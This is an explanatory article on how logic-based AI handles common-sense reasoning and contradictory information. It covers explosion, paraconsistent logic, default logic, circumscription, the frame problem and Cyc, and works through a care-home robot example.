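# Common-sense reasoning in computer systems and the tolerance of inconsistency

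## What is common-sense reasoning, and why is a contradiction a problem for it?

Common-sense reasoning means drawing plausible everyday conclusions from incomplete and fallible information. For example, someone who sees puddles all over the street infers that it has rained. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the 1950s to give computers the same ability. One of their most studied approaches uses formal logic. A program stores knowledge as sentences and derives further sentences from them by fixed rules.

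Everyday information often conflicts, which is a problem for classical logic, the standard system taught in university courses. In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every sentence. A program that follows it and holds two conflicting medical records about one patient can therefore derive anything about every other patient. People who receive conflicting reports do not usually reason like that. Logicians, computer scientists and psychologists have tried to work out what people do instead, and what a machine could do.

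### Everyday inference, specialist knowledge and proof

The computer scientist Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, describes common-sense reasoning as ordinary and usually inexpert. It deals with birds, chairs, people and plans, which nobody has defined exactly. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give several examples. If a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person, and the two are father and son, people know which is which. A cook who has run out of lettuce does not consider cutting up a polyester shirt for the salad. Someone who reads that a pin went into a carrot and left a hole assumes the hole is in the carrot. Each inference relies on knowledge that people rarely state, such as that shirts are not food.

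Common sense excludes specialist knowledge, although the boundary is vague. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, defines common-sense knowledge as roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world. It includes the fact that people play cards for fun, but not the fact that a king outranks a jack. Davis concedes that the content varies with place, time and culture, and has in mind a present-day, urban, middle-class child. Test designers draw a similar line. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of common-sense questions, includes a scale that runs from questions requiring "formal reasoning and specialized expertise" to those answerable with widely shared knowledge. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), crowdworkers sorted about 4,400 statements and classed 2,779 as everyday, meaning that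 people could meet such situations in ordinary life. "Touching a hot stove will burn you" was classed as everyday, while "Strict gun laws save lives" was classed as abstract, since no one can establish it from individual experience alone.

Mathematical proof differs from common sense in how firmly its conclusions stand. In a proof, as Davis explains, premises known with certainty lead by rules that are always valid to conclusions that are equally certain. Most everyday inferences offer less. Pierre lives in Paris and most Parisians speak French, so Pierre probably speaks French; but the news that he moved there from Seoul last week would weaken the conclusion. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, in *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, describe this as relaxing a demand for truth into a demand for plausibility, which leaves room for people to take conclusions back. (Logicians write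 such exception-allowing rules as "defaults".)

Perlis adds that mathematicians choose their axioms, whereas everyday reasoners have to learn about an existing world from data that is often flawed. A mathematician who finds a contradiction in a set of axioms can stop and replace them, but an everyday reasoner usually has to carry on, with no control over what the next informant will claim.

### The vocabulary of logic, and an example

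In logic, a *sentence* is a statement that is either true or false. Its *negation* is the sentence that is true exactly when the original is false. The negation of A is "not A", written ¬A. In the simplest case, a *rule* is a sentence of the form "if A, then B". A *knowledge base* is the set of sentences, including facts and rules, that a system stores and reasons from.

Suppose that a robot in a care home brings food and medicine to the residents, and that its knowledge base contains five sentences:

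1. Ana is allergic to penicillin. (hospital record)
2. Ana is not allergic to penicillin. (family doctor's record)
3. If Ana is allergic to penicillin, withhold penicillin from her.
4. Ben is diabetic.
5. If Ben is diabetic, serve him no sugar.

Rules 3 and 5 end in instructions, which are neither true nor false, so in the logic they stand for the statements "penicillin is to be withheld from Ana" and "Ben is to get no sugar". The common-sense part of the example is seeing that at least one of the records on Ana must be wrong, and that this has no bearing on what Ben should eat. The rules come from medicine, and no seven-year-old would know them.

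A sentence is a *logical consequence* of a set of sentences if no possible situation makes the whole set true and that sentence false. "Ben is to get no sugar" is a logical consequence of sentences 4 and 5, because in any situation where he is diabetic and the rule holds, he is to get no sugar. An *inference* is the step that a person or a program takes from some sentences to a new one. A sentence can be a logical consequence of others even if nobody ever infers it.

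A set of sentences is *inconsistent* if its members cannot all be true together. Sentences 1 and 2 make the robot's knowledge base inconsistent, and since one is the negation of the other, they form a *direct contradiction*. Other conflicts appear only after some reasoning. If the family doctor's record had read "penicillin is not to be withheld from Ana", no sentence in the knowledge base would have been the negation of another. The robot would have found the conflict only after applying rule 3 to the hospital record.

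### How one contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. This principle is called *explosion*, or in Latin *ex contradictione quodlibet*. It need not be assumed separately, because it follows from two steps that seem uncontroversial. Let A be "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and let B be any sentence, such as "Ben is to get sugar".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
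|---|---|---|
| a | A | The hospital record |
| b | not A | The family doctor's record |
| c | A or B | From line a: an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its parts is true |
| d | B | From lines b and c: at least one of A and B is true, and A is not, so B is |

The robot has now proved that Ben is to get sugar. Nobody disputes anything in Ben's own records, and sentences 4 and 5 still imply that he is to get none, so the robot has a valid proof of each answer. The same four lines would prove any other statement, such as that Ben is not diabetic or that the kitchen is on fire.

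The same result follows more directly from the definition of logical consequence. No possible situation makes sentences 1 and 2 both true, so none makes them both true and B false, which is all the definition requires.

Adding information does not help, because in classical logic whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows when the set grows. If a nurse did a skin test and entered a sixth sentence confirming Ana's allergy, the proof about Ben would still be valid. To block that proof, someone has to remove one of the two conflicting records or change the logic.

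A working program may still stumble on this proof, even though it does not derive all the consequences of what it stores. Many theorem provers answer a question by adding the opposite of the proposed answer to the knowledge base and then searching for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains a contradiction, the search can succeed whatever answer was proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), computers quite commonly hold inconsistent information, because of data-entry mistakes or because they draw on several sources, and no general algorithm can find every hidden contradiction.

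The encyclopedia credits the four-line argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, and reports that explosion became orthodox only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. It also says that nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed the principle. Tkaczyk (2024) disagrees in *The Principle of Explosion in the Stoic Logic*, arguing that in Stoic logic every sentence could already be derived from a sentence and its negation.

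Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a step in the derivation, usually the step to line d, which logicians call *disjunctive syllogism*. The Cologne School objected to it in the late fifteenth century. The step is sound when A is simply false. If the keys are in the coat or in the car, and they are not in the coat, they are in the car. In the derivation, however, the only support for "A or B" was A, and line d relies on the denial of A while A is still among the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* compares classical logic to Newtonian physics, which is accurate at ordinary scales and fails outside them. On this view, disjunctive syllogism remains safe where the information is consistent, as in sudoku puzzles and tax returns.

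### Inconsistent, trivial, and true contradictions

A theory is *trivial* if every sentence follows from it. A trivial theory is useless as a guide because it implies every claim along with its negation, and so doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Inconsistency means only that a theory contains a contradiction, but in classical logic every inconsistent theory is also trivial.

Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was inconsistent. It held that an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which require an electron accelerating in orbit to radiate. Physicists did not go on to infer every possible claim about electrons. The Stanford entry takes this as a sign that their reasoning was arguably not explosive, meaning that a contradiction did not imply every claim. A less ambitious explanation is that a contradiction did imply every claim,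 but the physicists sensibly did not draw those inferences.

A logic in which explosion fails is a *paraconsistent logic*. In such a logic, a theory can be inconsistent without being trivial. The robot could keep both of Ana's records without being able to derive that Ben is to get sugar.

A person can reject explosion without believing that any contradiction is true. The view that some contradictions are true is called *dialetheism*, a word that the philosophers Graham Priest and Richard Routley coined in 1981. Its best-known candidate for a true contradiction is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it is not true, because that is what it states. If it is not true, then what it states is the case, so it is true. Dialetheists accept that it is both true and not true. They believe only a few contradictions, so they generally need a paraconsistent logic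 to keep those few from implying every other sentence.

Reasoning with inconsistent information does not require believing that any contradiction is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) describes a range of positions. People with the mildest view only deny that arbitrary conclusions follow from inconsistent premises. Others hold that some inconsistent theories are worth studying, that some are possibly true, or, at the strongest, that some are in fact true. Most researchers in the field hold views towards the mild end. The mildest view is enough for the care home. Ana either has the allergy or does not, so one of the records is mistaken, and the robot needs a way to reason until somebody finds out which.

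### Three senses of tolerating inconsistency

For people or machines, "tolerating inconsistency" can mean three different things: holding contradictory beliefs, drawing conclusions from them, or acting while the contradiction is unresolved.

A person can accept contradictory beliefs, and a computer system can store them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* reports the usual view that people who are inconsistent are to that extent rationally defective. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued that even the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. Someone who discovers an inconsistency in their beliefs may see no easy way to remove it. The robot is in this position if it has no grounds for preferring the hospital's record to the family doctor's. It could restore consistency by deleting one record at random, but that record might be the correct one.

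*why gil harman should embrace* (2009), a blog post critical of Harman, describes two of his views. He accepts classical logic, including explosion, as the right account of what follows from what. He also thinks that people may sometimes knowingly keep inconsistent beliefs, provided they don't exploit the contradiction to reach spurious conclusions. These views are compatible because people are not obliged to infer everything that follows from their beliefs. They leave open which conclusions a reasoner may still draw, a question that a programmer has to answer in detail.

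Even correct reasoning can leave open what to do. Suppose that Ana has an infection, penicillin is on her list and the evening medicine round has begun. A robot that draws no conclusion about her allergy still has to decide whether to give her the tablet. If it waits, Ana goes without penicillin in the meantime, just as rule 3 would have required. The right choice depends on how dangerous each mistake would be and how quickly someone could check for the allergy, and neither sentence 1 nor sentence 2 contains that information.

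Evidence for one of these kinds of tolerance is not evidence for the others. A survey in which people agree with a statement and later with its negation is at most evidence of what they believe. They may never have considered the two together, so the survey doesn't show how they would reason from both. A proof that a paraconsistent logic blocks the inference to Ben's sugar establishes what follows in that logic, but doesn't show whether anyone reasons that way. A nurse who withholds the penicillin until the records agree is acting sensibly under conflicting information, but she may have believed the hospital all along or still be undecided, so her action doesn't show that she holds contradictory beliefs.

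Everyday anecdotes are just as hard to interpret. Perlis imagines a man who sees his wife drive past in her car, although he knows the car is in for repair. He stares, sees that the number plate is not hers, and returns to his earlier belief. Perlis describes him as briefly inconsistent and careful about what he infers in the meantime. But Perlis also allows for periods in which a person fully accepts neither the old belief nor the new one, and a man in that state would stare at the number plate in the same way.

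## How is common-sense reasoning written down in formal logic?

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) describes the Advice Taker, one of the first plans for a program with common sense. The program would hold a list of sentences in a formal language, deduce their immediate consequences, and carry out any that were instructions. McCarthy suggested crediting a program with common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew and was told. Users would improve the Advice Taker by making statements to it, and would need little knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy thought statements had an advantage over commands because their meaning depends less on their order, so a user could add afterthoughts.

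Later corrections were difficult to express in logic. Marvin Minsky, whom McCarthy had named as joint designer of the program, became a critic of the whole approach. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) objected that adding an axiom to a logical system can only permit more conclusions, so it cannot block an unwanted one. Minsky's example was the advice not to cross a road if a car is coming. A pedestrian can hardly ever prove that no car is coming. A program could try for a while to prove that a car is coming, and cross if the attempt fails. But classical logic has no rule for concluding that a statement is false because an attempt to prove it failed.

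Minsky also doubted that consistency was "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He thought it mattered more how a thinker handles a conflict and learns from mistakes. Over the next decade logicians found several ways to withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive, but their systems still needed facts that were consistent with each other.

### Why new facts must be able to remove conclusions

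Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding sentences never removes a conclusion. The standard example of why this is a problem is a bird called Tweety. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. When told that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, people drop that conclusion. In classical logic, both the conclusion and its negation now follow, so the knowledge base is inconsistent.

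Writing the exceptions into the rule does not help much. Nobody can complete the list, which would have to include penguins, ostriches, dead birds and birds with broken wings. Even with a complete list, a program would have to prove that Tweety was none of these before concluding that he flies, and it would usually lack the information to do so. According to McCarthy (1982), in *A Bird Can Fly*, Minsky used the example of flying birds in a 1982 address to argue that logic was unsuitable for common sense, including the newer logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn.

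Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* if new information can remove an earlier conclusion. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, count a 1972 paper by Erik Sandewall among the first on the subject. Sandewall proposed rules of the form "A, and unless B, therefore C", which let a program infer C if it has inferred A and cannot infer B.

A default such as "birds fly" can express a convention about what people need to mention, rather than a claim about statistics. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, imagines a customer who orders a birdcage and receives one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even without having mentioned that the bird flies. But a customer who wanted the cage for a penguin, and complains that the builder wasted money on a top, will lose in court, because the customer should have mentioned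 the penguin. The convention would give correct results even if most caged birds were flightless, though it would be inefficient.

McCarthy defended using defaults instead of probabilities on the grounds that people often do not have the numbers. Probability calculations also normally start from a fixed list of possibilities, whereas a default does not have to be rewritten when a new kind of exception turns up. He accepted that his method does not weigh evidence and suits cases where the information permits a snap decision.

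### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated the conclusions of defaults as beliefs that later observations may overturn. In his system a default is an extra rule of inference with three parts:

A : B / C

A is the *prerequisite*, B the *justification* and C the *conclusion*. The rule means: if A is among the beliefs, and B is consistent with the beliefs, add C. (A default can have several justifications.) The rule about birds is

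bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

A default rule allows a program to conclude, for any x, that x flies if x is a bird and nothing rules out that x flies. The program can then conclude that a bird named Tweety flies without first having to prove that Tweety is a normal bird.

A *default theory* consists of a set of facts, W, and a set of defaults, D. The difficult part is deciding which beliefs B has to be consistent with. If the check covered only the facts, two defaults with opposite conclusions could both pass, and applying both would produce a contradiction. The check must therefore also cover the defaults' conclusions, even though those conclusions depend on its outcome.

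Reiter dealt with this circularity by defining an *extension*, a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given the theory. An extension contains all the facts, all the logical consequences of its own members, and the conclusion of every default that applies. It contains nothing that lacks support. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, shows why support is required. Suppose Australians normally drink beer and one woman is Australian. A set containing the belief that she does not drink beer could meet all the other requirements, because that belief would block the default, but nothing in the theory supports the belief.

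The definition amounts to a test:

1. Guess a set of beliefs, E.
2. Keep only the defaults whose justifications are consistent with E.
3. Start again from the facts, and derive everything possible using classical logic and the remaining defaults, now treated as plain rules "from A, infer C".
4. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

If Γ(E) stands for the set that step 3 produces, E is an extension exactly when Γ(E) = E.

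If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, a first guess is that E contains only this fact and its logical consequences. Nothing in E conflicts with Tweety's flying, so the default applies and adds that he flies. The result is larger than E, so this guess is not an extension. If the guess also includes "Tweety flies" and its consequences, the same procedure returns the same set, which is the only extension.

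If we now add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, every set containing the facts is inconsistent with "Tweety flies", so the default cannot apply. The only extension contains "Tweety does not fly". The earlier conclusion no longer follows, and this happens without a contradiction or any change to the default.

This works because "no penguin flies" is a fact. If it is only another default, "penguins normally do not fly", the theory has two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them, because the definition does not favour the more specific rule. Brewka and colleagues show the same thing with a professor who heads a department, where professors normally teach and heads of department normally do not. To get the intended answer, that Tweety does not fly, whoever writes the theory can add "x is not a penguin" to the justification of the bird default, or give the defaults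 an order of priority.

### The Nixon diamond and other conflicts between defaults

Sometimes neither default is more specific. In the best-known example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican:

Quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

The example is called the *Nixon diamond* after its diagram, which has Nixon at the bottom, the two groups at the sides and pacifism at the top. If E contains "Nixon is a pacifist", it blocks the Republican default. The Quaker default then produces that same belief, so E is an extension. A set containing "Nixon is not a pacifist" is an extension for the corresponding reason. A set with neither belief is not an extension, because the defaults would add to it. Nor is a set with both, because it blocks both defaults and nothing then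 supports either belief.

A *sceptical* conclusion belongs to every extension, and a *credulous* conclusion belongs to at least one. Both "Nixon is a pacifist" and its negation are credulous conclusions, and neither is sceptical. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, accept the sceptical answer about Nixon, since it is hard to imagine what else a logic could conclude. They report that Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change, but they object that no procedure can pick out a single extension. Argumentation frameworks handle such ties differently, by comparing the arguments on each side.

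Some default theories have no extension at all. For example, applying the default "if it is consistent to assume A, conclude not A" contradicts the assumption that allowed it to apply. Antoniou describes two opinions about such theories. One is that people who write nonsense should not expect an answer, just as nobody blames a programming language for a faulty program. The other is that a logic should tolerate faults, because systems increasingly combine sources that are each sensible but cause problems when combined. Reiter proved that an extension always exists if every default is *normal*, meaning that its justification is the same as its conclusion. The bird default and both Nixon defaults are normal.

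Default logic also allows a reasoner to rely on assumptions that cannot all be true. Antoniou gives an example from David Poole, in which a robot has two arms and at least one is broken. By default, the robot concludes that an arm is usable if it can consistently assume that the arm is usable and not broken. The robot does not know which arm is broken, so each assumption is consistent by itself, and the only extension contains the conclusion that both arms are usable. A variant called constrained default logic requires the assumptions to be consistent together and gives two extensions, each with one usable arm.

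The stricter requirement of constrained default logic can rule out sensible conclusions. Suppose a traveller packs a sweater if she may assume bad weather and a swimsuit if she may assume good weather. If she is cautious and has no forecast, she packs both, although the two assumptions contradict each other. Ordinary default logic gives this result, but constrained default logic does not.

In first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", a program can in principle find a proof of any sentence that follows from given premises. Brewka and colleagues report that no algorithm can guarantee this for the consequences of a default theory. If the sentences contain no "all" or "some", an algorithm can work out what follows from a default theory, but the problem is still harder than in classical logic unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

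### Circumscription

McCarthy's alternative keeps the ordinary rules of inference and adds an assumption that exceptions are as few as possible. He introduced it in *Circumscription* (1980) as a way to formalise the leap from "these are the only such things I can find" to "these are the only such things". The version for defaults uses a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal":

for every x, if bird(x) and not ab(x), then flies(x)

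Classical logic cannot apply this rule to Tweety without a proof that he is not abnormal. Circumscription lets a system infer that he is not abnormal by making *ab* true of as few things as the information allows.

A *model* of a set of sentences is a possible situation in which all of them are true. Suppose that Tweety is the only object, and that the knowledge base contains the rule and "Tweety is a bird". It has three models:

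| Model | Is Tweety abnormal? | Does Tweety fly? | Is abnormality minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

The rule excludes the case where Tweety is normal but does not fly, which leaves three models. In classical logic, a conclusion must hold in all three, so it does not follow that Tweety flies. Under circumscription, it must hold only in the minimal models. The only minimal model here is model 1, in which Tweety flies, so the conclusion follows.

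If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, this rules out models 1 and 2, because Tweety flies in both. Model 3, in which Tweety is now a penguin, becomes the minimal model because no better one remains, so it follows that Tweety does not fly. New facts can remove earlier conclusions by changing which models are minimal.

The same idea can be written as a formula. Let A(ab, flies) be all the given information. Its circumscription is

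A(ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < ab]

Here ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there is". The letters p and z stand for possible replacements for "abnormal" and "flies", and p < ab means that p is true only of abnormal things, but not of all of them. The formula therefore means that the given information is true and that no replacements would keep it true with fewer abnormal things.

The letter z stands for the predicates that may vary while abnormality is minimised, and "flies" must be one of them. If "flies" were fixed, model 3 could be compared only with other models in which Tweety does not fly. Model 3 would then count as minimal, and we could no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

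Choosing what else may vary takes care. In a longer set of axioms by McCarthy, objects normally do not fly, birds are exceptions, and ostriches and penguins are exceptions among birds. If "bird" may vary too, it follows that the only birds are penguins, canaries and ostriches. If the names of those species may also vary, it follows that there are no birds, since a world without birds has the fewest exceptions. Adding particular birds, such as a canary called Tweety and an ostrich called Joe, restores the expected answers.

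McCarthy also separated different kinds of abnormality. Every object is unusual in some way, and a bird that cannot fly should still count as normal when we ask whether it has feathers. His axioms therefore refer to abnormal *aspects* of an object. In the Nixon diamond, one kind of abnormality would apply to Quakers who are not pacifists and another to Republicans who are. Nixon's case then has two minimal models, so circumscription, like sceptical default logic, does not settle whether he is a pacifist.

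### The frame problem and the Yale shooting problem

Many everyday defaults concern time. People assume that a parked car stays where it is and that a sleeping child stays asleep. The *frame problem* is how to describe the effects of actions without also listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives an example in which Alice is in a room and Bob enters. An axiom that whoever enters is in the room afterwards implies that Bob is now there, but not that Alice still is.

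We could add an axiom that people stay in a room when someone else enters. But a realistic description would need such an axiom for almost every combination of fact and action. Reiter instead proposed a single default rule, by which we conclude that a fact true before an action is still true afterwards if it is consistent to assume so. McCarthy proposed minimising abnormality, where a fact counts as abnormal if an action makes it stop being true.

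Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale University, tested the second idea on a short story. A person, usually called Fred in later accounts, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them. Waiting has no stated effect. By default, facts persist from each moment to the next. Fred should be dead at the end, but there are two minimal models:

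| Event | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | It stays loaded | It becomes unloaded (an exception) |
| Shoot | Fred dies (an exception) | Fred stays alive |

Each story contains one exception to persistence, and neither set of exceptions includes the other. Both are therefore minimal, so it does not follow that Fred dies. People reject the unintended story because nothing in it causes the gun to become unloaded. Minimising abnormality ignores causes, so an unexplained unloading counts the same as a death by shooting.

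Hanks and McDermott found the same difficulty when they restated the example in default logic, and concluded that the nonmonotonic logics they had examined could not represent this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz points out that their restatement used a default for minimising abnormality. They had not tried Reiter's own default about persistence, but it was doubted too.

One group of researchers responded by adding axioms that list the possible causes of each change. In the shooting story, such an *explanation closure* axiom might be that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone unloads or fires it. Waiting does neither, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) presents this as a method for worlds with fully specified actions. The method requires only classical deduction, but it depends on knowing every way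 a fact can change. The axiom would be false, for example, if a friend of Fred's secretly swapped the gun for an empty one.

A related solution uses *successor state axioms*, which state that a fact holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that these axioms solve the problem of writing the non-changes down compactly. Thielscher's fluent calculus addresses the remaining problem of efficiently working out which facts stay true after each action. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, still uses circumscription, but in a different way, in a formalism that can handle concurrent actions, indirect effects and continuous change.

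In 1987, according to Lifschitz, researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog closely resemble Reiter's defaults. Prolog treats "not B" as established if it fails to prove B, much as Minsky had wanted for the road. Later programs called answer set solvers could search for the extensions of many simple default theories.

These systems replaced some axioms about effects with rules that work in only one direction. In the shooting story, the classical sentence "if the gun is loaded, Fred is dead after the shot" also implies that if Fred is alive after the shot, the gun was not loaded. A program could therefore assume that Fred stays alive and reason backwards to an unloaded gun. A one-way rule does not allow that inference, so nothing supports the unloading and the unintended story is not an extension.

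### Cyc and its microtheories

None of these logics supplies the common-sense knowledge itself. Minsky warned in 1974 that "just constructing a knowledge base is a major intellectual research problem." The largest attempt to build a knowledge base by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat launched in 1984. According to Davis and Marcus, the original plan was to encode the content of 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopedia, together with everything their authors had assumed readers already knew. Lenat's team expected this to take ten years, but the work continued for decades. By the time of Davis and Marcus's survey, the version available to researchers held about 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

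The survey mentions reported successes in answering questions, refining web searches and analysing intelligence. Cyc's ability to reason about everyday matters is much less certain. Davis and Marcus complain that the project published very little in its first 15 years, and that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. The number of facts alone does not show how well a system reasons, since it can store millions of classifications without being able to work out that a polyester shirt does not belong in a salad.

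Cyc's engineers divided its large knowledge base into thousands of *microtheories*, contexts whose sentences share a set of assumptions, instead of trying to keep the whole consistent. Statements in separate microtheories may conflict, so Dracula can be a vampire in a microtheory about a novel even though there are no vampires in one about the real world. Within a microtheory, the firm statements must not contradict each other, but defaults may have exceptions. A microtheory can also inherit sentences from more general ones, so the engineers do not have to repeat basic facts about time or space in each.

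In the care home, the hospital record and the family doctor's record could go into separate microtheories. Each would be consistent, so the disagreement about Ana would no longer imply anything about Ben's sugar. But the robot must still either give the tablet or withhold it, and a question about Ana may get different answers in the two microtheories. A third microtheory that inherited both records would contain the contradiction again.

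### When the hard facts contradict each other

Default logic and circumscription can resolve a conflict between defaults, or between a default and a fact, but not between two facts. If rule 5 in the care home became a default, so that diabetics normally get no sugar but staff may make exceptions, the hard facts would still include the two conflicting records on Ana.

In default logic, every extension must contain the facts and all their logical consequences. Ana's two records imply every sentence, so the only possible extension is the set of all sentences. This set passes Reiter's test because rebuilding it from the facts produces every sentence without using the defaults. It contains both "Ben is to get no sugar" and "Ben is to get sugar", and since there are no other extensions, both are conclusions even under the cautious, sceptical reading of the default theory.

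Yuasa and Arikawa (1988), in *Pseudo Extension in Default Reasoning and Belief Revision by Model Inference*, repeat Reiter's results that a default theory has an inconsistent extension only if its facts are inconsistent, and that it then has no other extension. Yuasa and Arikawa then consider only theories with consistent facts.

Circumscription fails for a similar reason. It keeps only the minimal models of the given information. No situation makes both of Ana's records true, so that information has no models. The circumscribed formula is therefore inconsistent too, and every sentence follows from it in classical logic.

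A programmer who expects mistakes in medical records can avoid this by entering reports instead of plain facts. The knowledge base could state that the hospital *reports* that Ana has an allergy and that the doctor *reports* that she has none, which can both be true. Two defaults would then make each report credible unless something contradicts it. This gives a Nixon diamond with two extensions, one in which Ana is allergic and one in which she is not. Ben gets no sugar in either. The method protects only against mistakes in information that somebody has marked as fallible. If a clerk enters "Ben is diabetic" and "Ben is not diabetic" as plain facts, every sentence follows again, including that Ana can safely take penicillin.

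## Why do contradictions keep appearing in common-sense knowledge?

Default logic and circumscription need a consistent set of plain facts. Perlis argues that everyday reasoners cannot count on having one, because some of what they see, read and hear is wrong. Perlis believes that inconsistencies arise "in nearly all reasoning, nearly all the time", and that people resolve most of them too quickly to notice.

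### Nine examples and their sources

Perlis supports this view with nine examples, which fall into five groups:

| Source of the contradiction | Perlis's examples |
|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | A man sees what looks like his wife's car on the road while hers is in for repair |
| Faulty perception, memory or records | A reader gropes for a coffee cup that is not where he thought; a fall replaces one of a robot's stored beliefs with its negation; a written lock combination turns out to be wrong |
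| Words with two meanings | Someone who knows tattoos only as marks on the skin hears that a drummer "beat a tattoo"; two people argue about whether John is tall, but have different Johns in mind |
| Deception | Someone lies to a robot, which later proves the opposite |
| Flaws present from the start | A household robot leaves the factory with conflicting beliefs; Bertrand Russell finds a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's published set theory |

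The examples show how contradictions can arise, but not how often they do. Experiments on people are better evidence of that.

The contradiction about the car comes from three beliefs: that the wife's car is at the garage, that a car at the garage is not on the road, and that the passing car is hers. Together they imply that her car both is and is not on the road. After reading the number plate, the man gives up the third belief, which was the newest. Perlis uses such cases to criticise theories of belief change in which an agent always accepts new information.

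A reasoner can sometimes reject a new claim without further evidence. Perlis imagines a news report that the Hubble telescope has found a wobble in the orbit of "the first planet, Mars". A reader who knows that Mars is not the first planet accepts most of the report, but concludes that the planet must be Mercury.

The example of the lock needs more reasoning. A robot has a piece of paper with a combination on it, and the lock does not open. The robot has four beliefs:

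1. The paper shows the written combination.
2. The lock's combination opens the lock.
3. The lock's combination is the written combination.
4. The written combination does not open the lock.

Beliefs 2 and 3 together imply that the written combination opens the lock, which contradicts belief 4. Dropping any one of the three would restore consistency. The lock might be broken, the paper might be wrong, or the robot might have misdialled. At least one of the three beliefs must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which one.

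The robot therefore has to investigate, first by dialing the written combination several more times to check belief 4. If it then decides that the lock probably works, it can doubt belief 3 and try similar combinations, in case somebody miscopied a digit. Meanwhile, it treats belief 4 as evidence but may not yet accept everything that follows from it.

### Holding new information in a buffer

One remedy is to keep new information in a *buffer*, a separate store, until the system has checked it against the knowledge base. The family doctor's record on Ana would stay there until somebody found out whether it was correct, and the knowledge base would remain consistent.

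Perlis's first objection is that the stored beliefs are also in doubt. The hospital's record arrived first, but that gives the care-home robot no reason to trust it over the doctor's. If the robot doesn't know which record is wrong, it should stop relying on either, which in effect puts both in the buffer.

The second objection is that a system has to notice a conflict before it knows which beliefs to buffer. It can't buffer all its beliefs in case some of them conflict. Perlis gives the example of someone who plans to take the car in for repair early in the morning and then drive it to work. Neither part of the plan looks wrong by itself.

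The first objection is the weaker one, since a system could move both of Ana's records into the buffer and reason from what remains. But this works only for conflicts the system has found. To guarantee consistency, it would have to test each new sentence against everything the knowledge base implies.

### How hard it is to check for consistency

*Propositional logic* joins whole sentences with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", and cannot express "all" or "some". A set of its sentences is consistent if some way of labelling the basic sentences true or false makes every sentence in the set true. Five basic sentences allow 32 labellings, and three hundred allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms can reject huge numbers of labellings at once, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

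Checking consistency in propositional logic is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution showing that the answer is yes. ("Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Here the proposed solution is a labelling, and the computer checks that it makes every sentence true. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

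Whether such a method exists is the question of whether P equals NP, which was still open in early December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no algorithm can quickly check every propositional knowledge base for contradictions.

Programs could still check many useful knowledge bases. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that the answer could be no even if existing programs work well on the cases people care about. Some kinds of knowledge base are also easy to check. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one", a program can apply the rules until they produce nothing new, then look for a direct contradiction. This method would find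 the conflict in the care home even if the doctor's record says only that penicillin is not to be withheld.

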